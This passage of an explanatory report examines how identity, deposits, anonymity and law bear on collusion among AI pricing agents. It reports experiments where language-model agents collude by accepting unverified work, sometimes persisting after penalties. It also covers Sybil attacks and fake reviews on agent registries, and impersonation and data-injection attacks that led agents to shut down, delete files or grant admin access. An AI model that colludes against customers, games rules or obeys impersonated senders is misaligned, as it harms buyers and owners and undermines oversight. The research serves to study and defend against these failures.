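Without a deposit, every agent colluded. When the models were set to give their least random answers, a deposit of 1,000 was enough to stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from colluding, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000. At the most random setting, collusion fell close to zero for all the models only when the deposit reached 3,000 to 4,000.

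Informers also needed anonymity. They signed their reports with a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. Without this protection, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%, which the researchers attribute to fear of retaliation. A marketplace that wants informers may therefore have to identify agents when they register but let them report anonymously.

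Paying agents to report collusion works best against an explicit plan. The system manager accepts a report only if the accused agents go on to behave as the informer predicted, and pays nothing once the damage has begun. Agents that drift into high prices without an agreement may have no plan for an informer to report. Idowu and colleagues similarly argue that leniency assumes colluders know they are colluding.

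No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of identity verification on collusion. Liu and colleagues assumed verified identities in every condition, and the program in *Institutional AI* could always identify the firm to fine. A direct test would hold the market, the screen and the size of the fine constant and vary only the share of fines that reached the responsible owner. The experimenters would also have to tell the agents or their owners this share, because deterrence depends on what they expect.

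### Expelling one offender

A marketplace that catches two agents colluding might revoke one agent's credential and let the other keep operating. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (October 2026) tested whether collusion survives this kind of change.

Two agents each checked a piece of code and then judged each other's work. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading a complete log of it, but the log was always too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting work without the log usually earned more. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. After a pair's second collusive episode, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models.

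| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without an explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log and cancelled the reward for a correct one, so accepting could never leave an agent better off than rejecting. Agents that only compared gains with penalties would have stopped. Most continued, and two of the models usually did so even after a message named the violation. For such agents, a penalty may work mainly through the owner, who can reset or replace them, so it makes sense to ensure that the penalty reaches the owner.

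Cahyono also wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted such work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

When the reward continued, collusion often returned. Within five episodes it formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded in all 15 runs either way. Choosing a newcomer on a different model didn't prevent this, as collusion formed again in 69 of 90 such runs.

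Cahyono told some GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new and had no memory of earlier episodes. These agents accepted work without the log 73% of the time, the same rate as agents that hadn't been told, and none mentioned the replacement in their stated reasons. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing what an agent knows about its partner's identity. But it tested only one model, and the new partner had no verified owner who might face a fine.

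Expelling one offender is therefore unlikely to be enough while collusion is still profitable. A marketplace would also have to find the offender's partners, which is easier if its records link stable identifiers to past dealings. It would then have to deal with what those partners remember. Removing only part of the agents' memory often left the collusion in place. If Alder gave a new agent the old agent's full records, the new agent might well behave the same way under a new identifier.

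Removing the cause of the collusion worked best. When Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, agents that had been colluding read the logs and rejected nearly all the faulty work. Price-fixing has no simple remedy like this, because its cause is the profit from high prices. It is also less understandable than breaking a rule that makes honest approval impossible, and it may be less persistent. Cahyono tried two market games, but new agents didn't start out competing in them, so there was no baseline for comparison.

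### Training agents not to collude

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) changed the agents instead of the penalties. It used the same kind of game, but trained a model with rewards that depended on the evidence behind each verdict. The model lost a point for accepting work without the complete log and lost nothing for rejecting it. If the complete log had arrived, the model earned a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one, so it couldn't do well just by rejecting everything.

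After fewer than 200 training interactions, Qwen3.6-27B's share of collusive episodes on new tasks fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Its performance on its own work did not detectably change. The trained agent also kept following the rule when paired with an untrained agent that didn't, but the partner's behaviour stayed the same.

This approach works without identities, deposits or tracing, but it requires a developer or operator who wants an honest agent, and Alder's owner may prefer the profit. Birch's customers would also need some evidence that Birch was using the trained model. The method also depends on a precise test of whether an agent broke the rule. A program can check whether a log arrived, but there is no equally simple way to distinguish a collusive price of $90 from a competitive one.

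### When the law requires an agreement

Even perfect tracing leads to no fine if the agents' conduct is legal. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and that scholars still debate who should be liable when no human intended to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes tacit collusion as largely legal in the world's major economies. If Alder's and Birch's agents reached $90 just by watching each other's prices, a regulator could know both owners' names and still have no case, so the legal penalty F would be zero.

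The main US test case so far is a lawsuit by guests against several Las Vegas casino-hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. A federal appeals court upheld its dismissal in August 2025. The court found that competitors don't break the law merely by each choosing to adopt similar pricing tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* adds that the hotels were free to reject the software's recommendations.

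The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. That leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling also covers only each hotel's contract with the software company, because the guests had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels before the appeal, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. The Justice Department supported the guests.

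Other US developments favour plaintiffs. LexBlog reports that 26 landlords accused of using RealPage's software agreed to a $141.8 million settlement, which a court preliminarily approved in November 2025. California has also passed a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but firms may still adapt independently to their rivals' public prices. The European Commission can sometimes act against signals between competitors without imposing a fine. For example, Idowu and colleagues describe how the Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price rises. A similar remedy could restrict what pricing agents announce.

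The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible if its agent does something illegal. Bristows, a law firm, reports that this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, just as a business is responsible for its employees' actions. However, the guidance concerns consumer law and doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

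The CMA is also investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. Information sharing is easier to challenge than silent price matching. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes the use of AI to screen markets for breaches, which could make detection more likely.

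A marketplace could go further than the law by writing contracts that let it investigate any group of sellers whose prices stay unusually high and similar, then fine or suspend them if they have no good explanation. It would need to know who the sellers were, but it wouldn't have to prove that they had agreed on prices. However, it might punish sellers whose costs had risen. And if it earned a percentage of every sale, it might have little reason to push prices down.

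*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass behavioural tests in simulated markets before they set real prices. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents were steered towards extreme collusion, and another model couldn't detect the change by reading their reasoning. A certificate would therefore have to be based on the agents' behaviour rather than their explanations. The marketplace would also need a reliable identifier for each version of an agent, so that Alder couldn't get one version certified and then run another.

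One objection to certification is that it would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, since a human shopkeeper may lawfully follow a rival's price. The paper responds that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people partly because they find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. This response depends on evidence that agents collude easily, which for language models still comes almost entirely from simulated markets with a few sellers.

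## How disclosure can help agents coordinate against others

A marketplace has to know who its sellers are before it can punish them for colluding. Colluding sellers need similar information to punish a partner that undercuts them. An identity scheme can therefore help a cartel as well as the marketplace, depending on who can see the identities.

### Recognising the seller that cut its price

In the example of the two shops, Alder and Birch, each shop always knew which rival it faced. Suppose instead that sellers trade under names that can change, and that a colluding seller recognises a partner that has undercut it with probability q. A seller that nobody can identify escapes punishment just like one whose price cut nobody notices, so the earlier result for missed price cuts applies, with q as the probability. In the two-shop example, collusion holds if:

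d ≥ 1/(1 + q)

To collude, the sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 if they always recognise each other and at least 0.8 if they do so only a quarter of the time. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.7 could therefore collude under fixed names, but not at the lower recognition rate.

Hiding names doesn't always lower q. If only two shops sell the grinder, Birch can attribute any price it didn't set to Alder. Sellers can also answer any price cut with a general price war, without knowing who made the cut. But in a larger group, a price war also hurts the sellers that kept to the agreed price, so colluders have good reason to punish only the seller that broke it, which requires identifying that seller.

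### Threats in the US spectrum auctions

Bidders for US radio licences punished each other in this way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences for many regions in a single auction, which runs in rounds until nobody raises a bid. In the 1996–97 auction, it published every bid and the bidder's name after each round. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the 23,157 bids for signals between companies.

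In one case, the phone companies USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the top bidder since round 24. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was about Rochester. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to retake Waterloo, but it also bid for Rochester again. USWest then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

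Six of the 153 bidders regularly used such threats, with or without the coded digits. They won 476 of the 1,479 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. On two of the three frequency blocks, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Some of that gap came from differences between markets and from Sprint, which paid unusually high prices. After allowing for both, Cramton and Schwartz estimated prices of $3.06 for the six and $4.41 for the others. On the third block, where there was more competition, the two groups' average prices were nearly the same.

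The threats seem to have cost the government little directly. Cramton and Schwartz estimate a loss of $12–18 million on licences that companies won directly through threats, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They suspect a larger indirect loss, because a company that expects retaliation may never place a competing bid. That would explain the low prices, but so would better bidding by those six companies. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about any bidder's intent.

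### Auctions without names

The FCC first removed the coded digits by making companies choose from a short menu of bid amounts. In its 2008 auction, it also hid the bidders' names until the bidding closed, and explained in an official notice that this was meant to protect against anti-competitive strategies.

*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares this auction with one from 2006 that used a menu but showed the names. It counts bouts of retaliation, in which a company that lost its top position on one licence to a rival soon bid against that rival on a licence it had shown no interest in. By the strictest definition, the number of bouts fell from 38 in 2006 to 17 in 2008, and by the loosest from 317 to 275. Companies placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate fell more steeply, from about 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per thousand bids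 by the strictest definition.

Anonymity can't explain all of the difference, because the licences and the industry had also changed, and bidders in 2008 had fewer amounts to choose from. In an auction without names, 275 bouts still met the loosest definition, which suggests that it includes many coincidences, unless companies were good at guessing who their rivals were. Bajari and Yeo consider the results consistent with less collusion but not conclusive.

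Some companies objected to hiding bidders' names. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth. RCR Wireless reported that when the FCC considered hiding names in 2006, it answered a similar argument by saying that companies could already learn a lot from past licence sales. The FCC kept the names public that year because expected competition narrowly passed the threshold it had set.

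The practice has since become routine. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) describes limited information as one of the FCC's standard rules for an auction that opened in June 2026. According to the FCC's *Auction 113* (2026), 17 companies qualified to bid and seven of them bought 200 licences for about $3.57 billion.

### Published prices in the Danish concrete market

Denmark's competition authority once relied mainly on disclosure to fight collusion. Producers of ready-mixed concrete had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, typically of more than a quarter. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants and publish the prices each plant actually charged, expecting builders to use them to find bargains.

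*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, where four plants served almost the whole market. Prices there rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures appeared. Prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but that range shrank to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

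The researchers argue that secret discounts had kept the market competitive. A producer could win a customer with a low price before its rivals found out. Once the authority published each producer's prices, rivals could see who had cut them, so producers had less to gain from cutting.

Albaek and colleagues also considered ordinary causes. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages barely changed and the price of cement fell. But the researchers had no region without published prices for comparison, and the authority wouldn't share its data from before 1994. The timing makes their explanation convincing, though it can't exclude another local cause. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

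This case matters for any scheme of verified declarations because the authority, by verifying the price data, gave the producers information they could not easily have provided for each other. Their own trade association did not collect members' prices, and Albaek and colleagues doubt that it could have done so reliably. A member that gave secret discounts would have had good reason to lie about them, whereas the authority's figures came from real invoices.

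Signed and tested capability declarations could have the same effect. Suppose Alder's declaration includes its agent's instructions, which are to match any price cut within a minute. A buyer gains little from knowing this, but Birch learns that undercutting Alder won't be profitable. Without verification, Birch might treat the claim as a bluff.

### What language models do with a partner's identity

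Three experiments varied the information language models had about the agents they were playing with. Two measured cooperation, and the third measured how far a group split into factions. None measured collusion, because no customer or other outsider lost anything when the agents did well.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes a game in which two models each received ten points a round for 20 rounds. Each chose how many points to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. A model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so it did better by keeping its points, although both models did better if both contributed. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in the two-player games, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and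 Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

The effect depended on the instructions. When both models were told to maximise their own points, GPT-4o contributed about three points more per round if it believed it was facing itself. When both were told to put the common good first, it contributed about 2.3 points less. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, the largest change in any pairing fell from about four points to 1.3, and some effects changed direction. The experiment is good evidence that a name can alter a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help predict how.

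The pattern was more regular when models received a similarity score. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the shift to cooperation occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

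A small example shows why similarity could matter to sellers. Suppose two shops each set one price, high or low, for a single day. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 3 and the other earns nothing. If a shop considering a low price believes its rival will make the same switch with probability b, it expects to earn b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b from the low price. When b is above 0.5, this is less than the 2 it earns if both prices are high.

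A seller that reasons like this can keep its price high even if it doesn't value future profits, because the high price doesn't depend on punishing a price cut in a later round. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Some treat a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Others reply that the choice doesn't cause the rival to do anything, so a low price is always better. Kundu and colleagues found that some models reasoned in the first way, while GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as independent.

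The models were also easy to mislead. Kundu and colleagues told them which test the similarity score came from, and some of the tests were only random coin tosses or dice rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to those scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored them, though both sometimes cooperated when a meaningless score reached 100%. Cooperation was much harder with more than two players, so a crowded market may be less exposed to this effect.

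Capability declarations could provide the data for such scores, because many proposed declarations include the underlying model's name and test results. If Alder's and Birch's declarations listed the same model and nearly identical results, each agent could infer that the other reasons as it does. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties, but didn't test this.

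### Groups that split along visible labels

A partner's identity can also divide a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in games with a shared goal. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly voted on whom to remove until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. No agent gained from favouring others in its own model family.

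The researchers recorded whose votes agents later copied, then checked whether the resulting groups matched the model families. The groups matched in all 24 settings where agents saw family labels, and in none of the 12 settings without labels. Half of the labelled settings used false labels, and in those the groups followed the false labels more closely than the real families. Arbitrary colour labels such as teal and maroon also split the agents into groups, so the agents weren't just reacting to the reputation of a particular model.

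The split made the groups less effective. With true labels, average success fell from 96% to 81%, and groups needed about 30% more rounds to decide. The drop in success was about 4% in the leader election with nine agents, but 39% in the removal game with twelve.

In a market, this result could mean that visible labels either help or hinder collusion. Sellers whose agents run on the same model might favour each other and form a cartel within the larger group. But a cartel that needed agents from several model families to agree on a price might fail if they could see the labels. Mixing models already seems to make collusion somewhat harder, and visible labels might make it harder still.

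These three experiments provide only indirect evidence about prices. Two sellers deciding whether to undercut each other face much the same choice as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, so whatever makes the players cooperate could plausibly keep prices high. But some models refuse a deal when its unfairness to others is explicit, and cooperating in these games harmed no one. The closest evidence on collusion itself is Cahyono's experiment with code reviewers, in which telling agents that their partner was new made no difference. A direct test would give pricing agents the same costs and customers, and vary only whether they saw their rivals' fixed names, model names or no names.

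### Names for the overseer and job details for the agents

Del Giudice and colleagues suggest giving people more information about agents' identities than the agents get about each other. The software that coordinates a group would record each agent's model and provider, so that people could assign work, find faults and hold someone accountable. The agents would see only what they needed for the task, such as a partner's relevant skills. The FCC applies the same principle in its auctions, where companies must report their owners and bidding agreements to the regulator but cannot see their rivals' names during the auction.

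In the grinder market, Alder and Birch would register under their legal names. Other agents would see a temporary name such as "Seller 4", along with the price, delivery time and return terms. The marketplace would keep a private table linking each temporary name to a company. If its screens flagged a suspicious pattern, the marketplace could look up the sellers and fine them.

If the marketplace knew each seller's identity but hid it from the other sellers, it could trace offenders as well as before, while sellers would find it harder to recognise and punish a partner that had cut its price. They also couldn't compare their models or retaliate against an informer whose name they didn't know. The purpose is to keep rivals from recognising each other, unlike pseudonyms that protect a consumer's privacy.

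A permanent alias would achieve very little. After a month of trading against "Seller 4", Birch's agent could punish it as precisely as if it knew Alder's name, since a colluder only needs to recognise its partner. The aliases would therefore have to change often. But buyers would still want to see a seller's record, and a rating of 4.87 from 2,314 sales would identify the seller under any alias. The marketplace could show a rounded rating instead, but this would give buyers less information.

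Sellers could also identify themselves on purpose. In the 1996–97 spectrum auction, the company NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. Alder's agent could do the same by ending every price in 37 cents. Hiding names works better if agents also have few ways to send a signal, so the marketplace might require prices in whole dollars. The FCC limits signals by having bidders choose from a menu of bids, and it also forbids bidders for the same markets to discuss their strategies. The marketplace could adopt a similar ban, but it couldn't easily stop two agents from exchanging certificates on a private connection and telling each other which aliases were theirs.

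### Trusting whoever holds the table

Everyone would have to rely on the marketplace to keep the table secret and use it fairly. An employee could sell it to a cartel, or a hacker could steal it. If the marketplace also sold grinders, it would know which rivals it faced while they knew nothing about each other. Sellers and buyers would have trouble noticing any of this, because hiding the names also keeps outsiders from checking the marketplace's decisions.

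The FCC can earn that trust more easily because it doesn't compete with the bidders and it reveals their names when the auction ends, which allowed Bajari and Yeo to study the 2008 bids. An online market has no closing date, but it could publish its records after a delay or give an independent auditor access to the table. A delay is a weak protection where the same sellers compete for years. The Danish authority published its figures about three months late, and prices still rose.

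### When agents have to choose whom to deal with

Hiding bidders' names suits an auction because bidders don't choose each other. The FCC checks the companies in advance, and the licence goes to the highest bidder. But to order 200 grinders, Alder's purchasing agent has to choose a wholesaler. It needs to know whether the wholesaler delivers on time, whether its goods are safe and whom Alder could sue if the grinders never arrive. MetroPCS's objection is stronger here, because whether the deal is worth accepting depends partly on who the other party is.

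The marketplace could take over some of these risks. It might hold Alder's payment until the grinders arrive, guarantee refunds and vouch that every wholesaler meets a minimum standard. Alder's agent could then choose by price and delivery time, and learn the wholesaler's name only after placing the order. This would make the marketplace responsible for many more failures, and it would presumably charge for that.

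Another possibility is to show sellers' names only to buyers. Birch could get around this by registering a buyer's agent and using it to look up Alder's offer. Revealing names only after a purchase would make each look-up cost the price of a grinder, which might deter routine checks but not a cartel with a lot of money at stake.

Outside a marketplace, there may be nobody to keep the table recording which company each agent represents. When Alder's agent contacts Cedar's directly, the usual checks show each side the other's domain. A third party could instead issue a credential proving that Cedar is a registered wholesaler without naming it, but Alder would then have to trust that party to reveal the name after a dispute. For a large order, Alder would probably insist on knowing the name from the start.

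## Multiple, stolen and missing identities on open networks

Suppose Alder's purchasing agent asks on an open network, where no marketplace has checked the sellers, for quotes on 200 grinders. Five apparent wholesalers reply with prices within a dollar of each other. Valid signatures won't help the agent tell whether they are five competitors with similar costs, five colluders, or one company using five names.

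### Why a stranger can have many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that a network without a trusted authority can't rule out such attacks, except under conditions that large networks can't meet. An identity in Douceur's model can be as simple as the hash of a public key, and one computer can generate thousands of keys in minutes. Without an authority, a participant can learn whether two identities belong to different parties only by testing them or asking other participants.

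A test can show that identities belong to different parties only if it demands something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a network could give every applicant a different puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, and allow one minute. A company with 100 times a laptop's computing power could still obtain 100 identities. All the applicants also have to take the test at the same time. Otherwise even a laptop could solve one puzzle after another and register an unlimited number of identities.

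Asking other participants doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a network also accepts any agent that three members vouch for, and Birch's owner has enough computing power to pass the puzzle test three times. Those three identities can then vouch for any number of others, none of which has to solve a puzzle. With 20 identities, the owner can give each one 19 five-star reviews from the others, all with valid signatures.

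An attacker can also take advantage of tests held at different times. If 30 honest members test applicants whenever they like, someone with a single laptop can present a different identity to each group of three. Each group vouches for the identity it tested, so the attacker ends up with ten identities.

Without an authority, a network could prevent all this only if its participants had nearly equal resources, tested every identity at the same moment, and required more participants to vouch for an identity than there were dishonest participants. Agents run on anything from a phone to a data centre, so their resources are very unequal. Douceur adds that some networks rely on an authority without acknowledging it. A system that identifies computers by their network addresses, for instance, depends on the bodies that allocate them.

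Many agents can also share one identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential at once and inflate a vote. A network can prevent this by counting credentials instead of connections, but this fails if each copy can get its own credential.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, did almost nothing to prevent multiple identities. *Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation by the security company Wiz, found that anyone could read the site's entire database. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site set no limit on how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. People could also post as agents, because the site didn't check whether a model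 had written a post.

The average doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners. A few owners may have had most of them, and some people may have had several owner accounts. Agents on Moltbook voted on posts and earned "karma" points, so a few people could have produced what looked like a popular opinion. Wiz's figures show how easy that would have been, but not how often it happened.

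### Fake reputations in an open registry

The most detailed measurements of a live registry come from ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The standard provides separate registries for identities, reviews and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks wasn't yet running at that time.

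| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

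The number of agents per address is a poor guide to who controls them. On Base, 1% of addresses owned 54.9% of the agents, but some platforms register agents for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Ownership looks much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where an updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 264,877 addresses with an average of 1.2 agents each. However, Xiong and colleagues found that 85.2% of the agents there with usable descriptions used one of two templates. A limit of one agent per address would do little to stop someone who creates a new address for every agent.

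Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their first funds came from the same source. Unrelated people can share a source, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange, so the percentages may be too high. But the largest groups also gave similar scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automated reviewing than independent opinion.

Manipulating a score costs very little. The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new address. On every chain, at least 98.7% of reviews had no proof of payment or link to a task. One top rating was enough to lift the median agent above 90 out of 100. On Base that would cost $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. A single review could also ruin a competitor's score, because the registry sets almost no limits on ratings. One agent had 1,552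 reviews averaging 99.9, and a rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

### Ownership links and trust links

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, requiring each review to refer to a real payment or task, and capping the influence of each funding source. A seller could still pay itself through a second address and get the money back, minus fees. The cap would treat all customers of one exchange as a single reviewer, and a careful attacker could avoid it by funding each address from a different source. Reliable ownership records would work better, but someone would have to collect and check them, and owners would lose some privacy.

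*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the damage that false identities can do, without identifying them. Agents limit how much money they trust each other with, and these limits cap the payments that can reach a stranger. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $500 in trust to a group of identities that Birch's owner controls. Even if the owner adds a thousand identities to the group and has them all trust each other without limit, the honest agents can't lose more than $500.

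This protection also excludes honest strangers. If nobody on the network trusts Cedar yet, Alder's agent can't pay it, even if Cedar's grinders are good.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad record can abandon its identity and register under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how this disadvantages honest newcomers. In its model, players meet a random partner each round and can see the record under the partner's current name. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them.

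Players with permanent names can keep cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, gain an extra point and return in the next round as a newcomer. Established players can't tell honest newcomers from returning cheats, so they can make this unprofitable only by treating all newcomers badly.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. Under Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players would have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to cancel the benefit of cheating and starting again as a newcomer. This would lower the average value of a newcomer's first round from 1 to about −0.05. Established players recover part of what newcomers lose, but the average player is still about half a point worse off over a ten-round stay.

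Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. If a is the share of players who leave each round, the share of the total benefit lost is:

a/(2 − a)

The loss is about 5% when a is 0.1 and 11% when a is 0.2. It could be a serious problem for agents that exist for only a few minutes, unless their records belong to their owners.

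In a real market, newcomers would get worse terms. Cedar might have to ship its first grinders before the buyer paid, or sell them below cost until it had reviews. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a cheat can avoid this stage by buying an established identity along with its reviews.

### Entry fees and deposits

An entry fee also makes it expensive to start again and lets established members treat newcomers well. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating can keep poor players out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a wealthy player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for one extra point. A poor player expects to earn only about 10 in total, so would not pay it.

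A refundable deposit is cheaper than an entry fee for honest members because they get it back. But unlike an entry fee, a deposit requires someone to decide who forfeits it, and the members of an open network may not agree on who that should be.

### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once per network. An intermediary checks who is applying but never learns which identifier it has approved. They compare the procedure to signing a sealed envelope. The applicant seals a letter containing the new identifier in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant then removes the letter and can show the signed identifier to other members.

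Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature. A personhood credential, as it is now usually called, proves that its holder is a distinct person without revealing which one. A cheater could return under an ordinary name, but other members would have good reason to distrust anyone who didn't present one of these credentials.

The intermediary is the kind of authority that Douceur's argument requires. It might check passports, which would exclude people without documents, or scan faces, which would put off people who don't want a scan. Birch's owner could still pay 20 people for the use of their credentials, so the scheme makes false identities more expensive without ruling them out.

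Personhood credentials can limit each person to one credential, but not to one agent. One person could run 100 agents under a single credential, and a mistake by any of them would damage the record they all share. Replacing lost credentials is also difficult. If the intermediary issues replacements freely, a cheat can escape a bad record by claiming to have lost the credential, but if it refuses, an honest person whose key was stolen may be shut out for good.

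### Stolen and impersonated identities

A permanent identity with a good record is also worth more to a thief. The Moltbook database contained the access token of every registered agent, so anyone who found it could have posted as any of them, including those with the most karma. Some agents had also sent each other keys for other services, including OpenAI's, in private messages, so a thief could have used the leak to get into accounts elsewhere.

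An impostor may only need to copy a name. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel the researcher and the agent already shared, the agent detected the impersonation by checking the account's permanent ID. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and give the researcher administrator access.

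*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports similar results for widely used products. In its test attacks, email assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic named the wrong sender when a user asked who had written a message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attributed an outsider's message on the chat service Slack to an administrator. The tests show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

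The agents relied on names in text that an outsider could influence, so the attackers didn't have to break any cryptography. A safer design would have ordinary software check the sender's key or permanent account number and pass the result to the model separately. But an owner who contacts the agent from a new account would have to link that account first, which could be a problem in an emergency. The check also doesn't help when an attacker has taken over the sender's own agent, because the key and account are still genuine.

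### Five-minute and thirty-day credentials

If Cedar learns that someone has copied its agent's key, the issuer can revoke the credential, but every agent that might accept it has to find out. An open network may have no shared place to publish revocations, and a self-made identity may have no issuer. Expiry dates avoid this problem because each agent can check the date for itself.

Suppose a thief uses Cedar's identity to place one order a minute. The thief can place at most five orders if the credential lasts five minutes, but up to 43,200 if it lasts thirty days and the revocation never reaches the sellers.

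The comparison changes if the thief can also renew the credential. Suppose Cedar takes three days to notice the theft:

| | Five-minute credential | Thirty-day credential |
|---|---|---|
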